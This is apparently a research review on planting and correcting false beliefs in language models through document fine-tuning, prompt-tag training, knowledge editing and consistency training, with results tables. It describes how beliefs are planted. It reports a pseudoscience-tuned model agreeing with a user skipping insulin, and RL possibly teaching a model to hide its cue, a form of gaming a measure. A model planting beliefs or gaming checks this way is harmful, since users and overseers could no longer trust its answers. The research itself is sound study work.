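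A planted belief spread further when the documents were more varied. The researchers always used 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they generated them from. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description. Greater variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it led the model to use the claim much more in related tasks. Repeating a claim can therefore lead a model to consistently give a wrong answer without much of a misconception behind it.

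The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions also predicted fairly well how successful the planting would be (R² of about 0.6 on most tests). Most claims took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but egregious ones needed more. Larger models held the planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

### Believing whatever the prompt states

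Document fine-tuning requires a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any claim in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put each claim in a special tag before its document. The model learned to continue the text as if the tagged claim were true. The researchers then put new claims in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

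An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new claims from the same generator as the training claims, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 claims added about 0.1. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

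The model often worked out the consequences of a false claim for itself, so one false sentence could produce a series of consistent answers. When the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this, and calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. A similarly trained OLMo model, given the claim that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925, invented a Pacific route from Southampton to Honolulu and described the passengers.

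These beliefs didn't withstand challenge as well as those from fine-tuning a separate model on each claim. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The new method did better on this test than prompting the original model, but worse than fine-tuning.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised its scores, but the researchers warn that training directly on this measure of belief also made the scores less trustworthy, because the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before.

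For this reason, they also looked for hidden doubt with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It first estimates how activations in a middle layer will affect the final layer:

predicted final activations ≈ J · h,

where h is the list of activations and J is a matrix fitted for that layer. It then applies the model's output step, as the logit lens does, and the researchers measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared.

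These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but not when the trained model did. The trained model's readings were at or below the level for true facts, before and after reinforcement learning. A faulty lens is unlikely to explain this, because models with one planted claim still showed signs of falsity when they processed other false claims. But the same false statements produced clearer signs of falsity when they appeared in the prompt outside the tag, so the tag may suppress these signs without changing the model's underlying knowledge.

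After training on at least 1,000 claims, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim about 90% of the time. It was mostly following the tag openly, since it acted on the claim without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

Fine-tuning separately on a single claim made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, including places and substances unrelated to the claim. The new method largely avoided this side effect. Training on one consistent fiction may therefore make a model more likely to accept false claims in general.

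### Teaching models a pupil's algebra mistakes

Pupils learn faulty procedures as well as false facts. For example, some multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 4) becomes 6x + 4 instead of 6x + 12. In their study of algebra errors, Liu and colleagues trained three small models on procedures like this one. They first taught each model to solve 16 types of linear equation correctly at least 90% of the time, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions containing one mistake, using between 100 and 3,200 examples.

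Trained this way, the models overapplied the mistake and became worse at solving equations. When the researchers added one correct example for every four faulty ones, the models largely limited the mistake to the right types of equation. A pupil's misconception affects only certain types of problem, and the models learned this limit only from examples where the misconception didn't apply.

By contrast, when the models were trained on enough examples of ten mistakes together, they learned to reproduce the mistakes, but their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety helped the models tell correct reasoning from faulty reasoning. Because the models could still solve the equations correctly on request, they are more like a teacher who knows what mistakes pupils make than a pupil who makes them.

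The models needed the worked steps to learn the mistakes. When the training examples gave only the wrong final answers, the models reproduced the intended mistake less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw, and less than 1% of the time for some mistakes. They didn't infer the faulty rule from the wrong answers alone. If larger models are similar, an ordinary model is more likely to pick up a mistaken way of reasoning from text that explains the reasoning than from a list of wrong answers.

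### Narrow training that changes unrelated views

A planted idea can also spread to logically unrelated subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The model's views then shifted in the same direction on crime, the environment and even food. The right-leaning models also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, and the left-leaning ones to turn left.

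In a second set of experiments, on science and pseudoscience, the researchers wrote 100 questions about food safety and answered each in three ways: accurately, pseudoscientifically, and accurately but in the style of a wellness magazine. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set of answers, then had another model score how credulous or wellness-like each fine-tuned model's answers were. The table shows the original score and how much it changed.

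| Subject of the questions | Original score | After accurate answers | After accurate answers in wellness style | After pseudoscientific answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
| History | 0.11 | −0.08 | +0.35 | +0.86 |
| Unrelated control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

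These changes partly reflect style, since scores also changed a lot on control questions, where they should have stayed the same. In the political experiments, scores on the control questions hardly changed.

Stronger evidence comes from conversations with users who expressed dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, the model with wellness-style training scored 0.58, and the model with pseudoscientific training scored only 0.10. When a user said that blocked chakras caused type 1 diabetes and described skipping insulin, the model with pseudoscientific training agreed with the explanation, even though the food-safety answers it was trained on had taught it nothing about diabetes.

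The model seems to connect these answers because the same kind of person would give them, which fits the earlier suggestion that models infer what sort of author they are continuing. A theory of food safety could hardly produce these results. The wellness-style answers contained accurate information, yet they made the model less likely to correct people. Similarly, a model that had learned to answer like a snobbish lover of classical music gave right-leaning answers on some social questions but left-leaning ones on the environment. Graham and colleagues say that they don't yet know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas.

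Putting five training examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, moved the original model's answers in much the same directions, though usually less far. So the model already associated the views with one another, and fine-tuning strengthened the effect. This coherence could mislead someone looking for misconceptions. A model might give predictable wrong answers to many questions because they suit one type of speaker, even though none of the answers follows from another.

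### From planted beliefs to ordinary errors

Planting experiments show that models can hold connected false beliefs. The best evidence comes from plausible false claims planted by fine-tuning on documents. Models used these claims in new tasks and defended them in arguments, and in several cases the stricter probe couldn't detect them. The experiments don't show that ordinary errors are usually like this, because the researchers supplied much of the coherence. They described a consistent false world and trained the model on thousands of documents that agreed with it.

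Pretraining text, by contrast, rarely describes what would follow from a false idea. Some people write that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun, but hardly anyone describes a hot July in Sydney, because July there is cold. The consequences of a false idea are usually false too, so people who write from experience contradict the idea without mentioning it. The document experiments suggest that a model trained on such text would learn to repeat the claim but seldom apply it elsewhere.

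Pseudoscience and conspiracy theories may be exceptions. Their supporters write books, articles and forum posts that agree with one another and explain away contrary evidence. These texts are much closer to a set of synthetic documents, so homeopathy might be a better place than the seasons to start looking for coherent misconceptions in ordinary models. However, fine-tuning after pretraining may suppress many of these beliefs, and a model that expresses them could be imitating the people who hold them.

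The tests for planted beliefs would work just as well on an error that nobody planted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that checking whether a planted belief has taken hold is much like checking any other belief, and has the same problems with role-play and context. It also suggests that how much a belief varies with context depends mainly on its subject rather than how the model acquired it. A researcher could therefore take a mistake that a model makes consistently and test whether it affects practical tasks and estimates the way the cake claim did.

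Each related question would have to be asked in a separate conversation. Once a model has written that summer comes from being nearer the Sun, that sentence is part of its input, and the model may make its later answers consistent with it, as Sutradhar and Roger's models did with the claims in their tags.

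## Does corrective training change the belief or only the answer?

Suppose a model attributes summer to the Earth's distance from the Sun and answers that a planet on a circular orbit could not have seasons. Its developers then train it on many texts that attribute the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis but never mention circular orbits. If the training changes only the answer, the model will cite the tilt when someone asks about summer but still answer that a planet on a circular orbit could not have seasons. This is surface compliance, in which the model gives the trained answer in the contexts the training covered while the earlier belief still governs others. If the training changes the belief, the model should answer that a tilted planet on a circular orbit has seasons, and should use the tilt when it writes a program to simulate Sydney's temperature. The model might also blend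 the two ideas, as many Greek pupils blended ideas about force, and explain that the tilt causes summer by bringing one hemisphere nearer the Sun.

Asking in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun would be a poor follow-up question, because someone can understand the tilt and still think the answer is July. A follow-up is also useful only if the model got it wrong before the training. If the model already answered correctly that Sydney has winter in July, we can't use its correct answer afterwards to judge what the training did.

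### Following one edit through its consequences

A simple version of this test uses knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, collected thousands of edits, along with questions whose answers should change or stay the same after each edit. One edit gives the singer Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table uses this edit to illustrate the six kinds of question. Its scores come from *SUIT* (2025), which tested AlphaEdit, the editing method described earlier, on 100 edits about well-known subjects.

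| Question after the edit | Correct answer | AlphaEdit's score on questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name)? | Carminowe | 100% |
| Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 21% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 48% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | 0% |
| Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before | 100% |
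| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 60% |

The edit carried over to another name for the same person, but mostly not to the facts it implied. Two other editing methods also scored zero on the question about the founder, which is odd, so the cause may be how the test was run. But *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes logical implications, like the one about Carminowe's sibling, as the hardest kind of follow-up question. Some of the better scores may be too high, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the benchmark's follow-up questions appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by repeating what it has just learned.

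Cohen and colleagues originally found similar results, counting only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer before the edit. Across three editing methods, GPT-2 got 27–39% of the logical implications right and kept only 34–39% of the facts that should have stayed the same, such as the name of Prince's mother. A wrong follow-up answer may therefore mean that the edit damaged what the model knew about the subject, rather than that an old belief survived.

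Researchers read 200 of GPT-2's failures after editing it with a method called ROME. The model gave its old answer in only 27% of them, avoided answering in 31% (for example, by writing "unknown"), and wrote something else that was wrong or irrelevant in 42%. Edits about well-known subjects were especially unlikely to change the model's answers about related facts. In one model, ROME's score on logical implications was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, probably because a popular subject has more facts connected to it.

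Models did much better when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the model unchanged and began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could evidently work out many consequences of a fact in its prompt, but editing its parameters didn't lead it to do so. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in more recent methods. For instance, an edited model may correctly name the new prime minister but fail to name the prime minister's party.

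### Giving an answer and choosing it

Even the edited fact may be less firmly learned than it appears. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "surface compliance" for when an edited model gives the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it when its old answer is offered beside it. They used 1,000 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly.

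| Editing method | Gives the correct answer to an open question | Chooses the correct answer over its old one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit taught the model to produce hundreds of new answers but hardly changed which answer it preferred. AlphaEdit changed both the answers and the preference, but the model got steadily worse at standard tests of general ability as the number of edits increased.

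Gu and colleagues' study is one of the few to correct a model's own errors, though "belief" may be too strong a word for some of them. When asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the model answered "Aubert". It then wrote a supporting passage that described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. The researchers treated an answer as a firm belief if the model repeated it after reading its own passage. This test is weak because models tend to follow whatever text they are given. A passage supporting the correct answer raised how often the unedited model chose that answer from 34% to 89%.

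A model may also learn to associate a word with a subject without learning what connects them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods by adding "not" to prompts. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't when the sentence ends in "is not". On the set of facts that includes this one, edited versions of Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 96–98% of the time without "not" and 67–77% with it. The results were also poor on two other sets, but on a fourth the models gave the new answer after "not" only 4–8% of the time.

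Some unedited models may make the same mistake with facts they learned in pretraining, since the word most strongly associated with Darrieux is a likely completion of either sentence. The result of a reversed experiment is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues edited Llama to say that her language was *not* English, and made similar edits for other facts in the set. The model then asserted the denied answer 76–86% of the time.

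They also asked models to judge whether the edited claims were true. After being edited with MEMIT, a version of ROME that can change many facts at once, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93% of the time but judged the same claims true only 37% of the time.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Fine-tuning a model on questions with correct answers is a more common way to fix its errors than editing, and it affects more of the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the training answers are new to the model. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it, and as firmly known if its most probable answer was always right.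 The facts in between were those it could produce some of the time.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and learning them harmed its answers to other questions. Across all the training runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy on new questions fairly well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The harm came late in training. When the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still got 96% of firmly known test facts right. When they continued until it had learned every training example, it got only 56% right.

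Fine-tuning can also improve answers to questions it never covers. A model fine-tuned on facts it already knew firmly correctly answered 60% of test questions about facts it partly knew. Fine-tuning on partly known facts instead raised this to 70%. None of the test answers were in the fine-tuning data, so the model had probably become better at recalling what it had stored. If a model's error about the seasons is a failure of recall, correcting its answers to a few other astronomy questions might similarly fix the error without changing any belief about the seasons.

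A model that already gives the tilt explanation some of the time should therefore learn the correction quickly, while slow learning would suggest that the model lacks the explanation altogether. But a firmly held wrong idea might also slow the learning, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't test misconceptions.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied the harm to existing knowledge by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

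The damage depended on how much the new names resembled real ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, a million new facts did almost no harm. Bergadena's location implies nothing about Milan's, so a change in a related answer can show that the model has worked out a consequence only if the answer changes in the direction that the correction requires.

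Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

loss = prediction loss + λ × difference from the saved copy's probabilities,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on the known ones fell by only about 2 points. For someone correcting a misconception, such a penalty might also protect the errors that ought to change, since it favours the model's earlier answers whether they are right or wrong.

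### Training on what a fact implies

If a model doesn't work out the consequences of a correction during training, someone can write them down and train on those as well. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had the model do this itself:

1. Start with a statement, which may come from a trusted source or from the model.
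2. Prompt the model to write other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true.
4. Label every statement true or false, choosing the most probable set of labels that is logically consistent. If the starting statement is true, everything that follows from it must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

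The probability of a set of labels is the product of the individual labels' probabilities. An example with invented numbers shows how the method might affect the distance theory of the seasons when the model supplies the starting statement and nobody has checked it.

| | Model with a fragment | Model with a coherent misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun | 0.6 | 0.6 |
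| Probability that the Earth is nearest the Sun in July | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability that Australia has winter in July | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Best consistent labels if the first statement is true | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.006 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 |
| Best consistent labels if the first statement is false | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.304 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 |

The method labels a false statement false if the model's other answers outweigh it, as they do when the error is a fragment. But when the statement is part of a coherent misconception, the method labels it true and then trains the model on it. Without a trusted source, this kind of training should therefore remove isolated errors and strengthen connected ones.

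The results suggest that many errors are isolated, at least in Llama 2 7B, the old and fairly small model that Akyürek and colleagues used. With no outside information, the method raised the model's accuracy at judging claims about people, places and things from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy rose only to 77.5%. The researchers also tested the model on pairs of opposing claims, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model accepted both claims in 34% of pairs before training and 19% afterwards, but even after training it judged both correctly in only half of the pairs.

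When the starting statements were new facts, deductive closure training helped the model use them to answer questions that needed several steps. With ten new facts, the model got 0.7% of these questions right after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 new facts, the scores were 4.1% and 15.4%.

Deductive closure training also helped with reversed facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model named a celebrity's parent correctly 95% of the time, but named the parent's child correctly only 2% of the time. After deductive closure training, it named the child correctly 48% of the time and the parent 88% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from the model writing out the reversed sentence and then learning it. A stricter test would use only consequences that never appeared in the generated text.

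Training on questions that require the new fact may work better still. According to *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models recalled new facts well after ordinary fine-tuning but had little ability to reason with them. Practice on questions that depended on the facts improved their reasoning substantially. This result is some of the best evidence that training can change more than the answer a model gives.

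### Training for consistent answers

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer, but developers can train models to answer more consistently. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but are likely to draw a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases and tested it on new questions, each in up to eight wordings.

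After training, the share of questions the model got right in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, but the share it got right in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The same pattern appeared when other models wrote the test paraphrases, and on a second set of questions, though the gains there were smaller. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model more reliable on facts it could already state, and didn't add to its knowledge.

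For some questions, the training seems to have removed the occasional right answer. The model answered 61.7% of the questions wrongly in every wording before training, and 64.6% afterwards. On a paraphrase test for misconceptions, it would have appeared to have more of them after training, although nothing had taught it a new false idea. Interpreting a model's consistent answers therefore requires knowing whether it was trained to be consistent.

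*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it, and check that they would choose the same option for both versions. It measured inconsistency as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question, averaged over all questions. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's average deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16, and its accuracy rose slightly. On mathematics, its deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%, so part of the gain in consistency came from getting questions wrong more consistently across wordings.

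Llama's gains are also less impressive than they look, because Choi selected questions that this model had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would probably have made it more consistent on them. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, became more consistent in three out of four cases. In any case, the training taught a checking procedure. A model that attributes the seasons to Earth's distance from the Sun could paraphrase the question, check its answer and make the same mistake both times.

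### Training on what people prefer

Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which could affect factual errors. A rater who knows that Earth's tilt causes the seasons will mark down an answer that attributes them to distance from the sun. The model may then learn that the explanation is false, or only that raters dislike it. A rater who doesn't know the cause may prefer the answer that sounds more confident or matches what they already think.

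Evidence suggests that fine-tuning can make answers more appealing without adding knowledge. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 study which found that models fine-tuned on example answers mostly learned the style of those answers. Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result by updating only the attention layers, which control how a model draws on earlier text, and freezing the layers thought to store most facts. In their main experiment, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned only 1% of the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, the same restriction raised the rate at which another model preferred its answers from 38.8% to 47.2%. Neither experiment used human ratings, so they show what is possible, not what preference training usually does.

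Fine-tuning can also change content. Kalai and colleagues noted that it removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models pick up in pretraining. But a model that no longer repeats a conspiracy theory may have lost the idea, or may have learned not to bring it up. An experimenter can't tell which by asking about the theory directly, and would have to give the model tasks where the theory matters but the prompt doesn't mention it, then compare its responses from before and after fine-tuning.

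Models' tendency to agree with users makes this harder to judge. Fine-tuning made Ying and colleagues' truth probes worse at detecting answers that a model had changed to agree with a user. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed how the model represented such answers, but this doesn't show that the user's claim became a belief.

A model that gives up the distance explanation when a user objects may have been corrected, or it may only be deferring to the user. To tell which, the experimenter can have another user object to the tilt explanation. If the model gives that up too, it is deferring to the user. The experimenter should also repeat the original question in a new conversation, where the objection is no longer part of the input.

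### Old answers that survive an edit

A model may still store its old answer after a successful correction. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old answers in three models edited with ROME or MEMIT. One edit made a model answer "krypton" instead of "radium" when asked what Marie Curie discovered. The researchers trained a mask, a set of on–off switches for the edited parameters, to make models prefer their original answers again while switching off as few parameters as possible. They trained a single mask on many edits, then tested it on edits not used in training.

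A mask that switched off 4.5–15% of the parameters in an edited layer restored the original preference for 68–82% of these new edits. The mask contained no information about the facts involved, so the old answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues found that the edits worked by producing an unusually strong signal that drew too much attention in later layers and drowned out the old fact. When they applied the mask during editing, so that the edits couldn't use those parameters, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

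This helps explain why ROME and MEMIT edits rarely spread to related facts. If the model's other knowledge about Curie still connects her to radium, a question asked another way may avoid the altered signal. But both methods change only one layer or a few neighbouring ones, so it isn't surprising that the old fact survives in the others. Fine-tuning usually changes far more of the model, and its effects may be harder to undo.

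Earlier edits can also interfere with later corrections. Gu and colleagues taught Llama the correct answers to their 1,000 questions, then wrong ones, then the correct ones again. With the editing method AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79% of the time after the first round but only 57% after the third.

A model's old knowledge may resurface when it reasons. *CRANE* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, reports that reasoning models detect contradictions between an edit and their prior knowledge, and reason about them. If a model has learned to answer "krypton" but retains the reason Curie won her Nobel Prize in chemistry, a long enough chain of reasoning could lead it back to "radium".

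People keep old ideas too, as Shtulman and Valcarcel's adults did, so the survival of an old idea does not by itself show that a correction has failed. Those adults can use the fact that the Earth revolves around the Sun to explain the length of the year or follow news of a space mission, so they mostly reason from the new idea even though the old one still slows them down. After many single-fact edits, by contrast, a model uses the new answer for only a few questions and the old one for the rest. Models trained to reason with a new fact seem closer to the adults.

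### Correcting an error that nobody planted

Most of these studies can't show how correction affects an ordinary misconception, because they didn't start with one. Cohen et al. and Liu et al. mostly replaced true facts with false ones. When an edited model goes back to giving French as Darrieux's language, it is returning to the truth, which the rest of its knowledge supports. Correcting a real error would replace a falsehood with a truth, and the model's other knowledge might help the correction spread. The results for invented facts may therefore make correction look harder than it is.

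Gu and colleagues corrected real errors, but the errors were about isolated facts, such as who discovered an asteroid. Few other facts depend on these, so there were few related answers to check. Akyürek and colleagues also reduced real errors, but they looked for contradictions only within pairs of similar claims.

Researchers already have most of the tests they would need to study whether correction changes the belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which planted beliefs about cheating in training tasks, used nearly all of Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief depth. It also checked whether models judged examples of the cheating more favourably. A study of correction could run similar tests before and after training, and add a truth probe.

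An experiment to test whether corrective training changes the belief or only the answer would have to start with a false idea that the model applies to several related questions, which rules out most of the errors researchers have corrected so far. Researchers would train the model on an explanation of why the idea is wrong, but leave out some of the consequences so that they could test those afterwards. They would give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on an unrelated subject. If its answers about the original subject also changed, then some of the apparent correction in the first copy came from fine-tuning in general.
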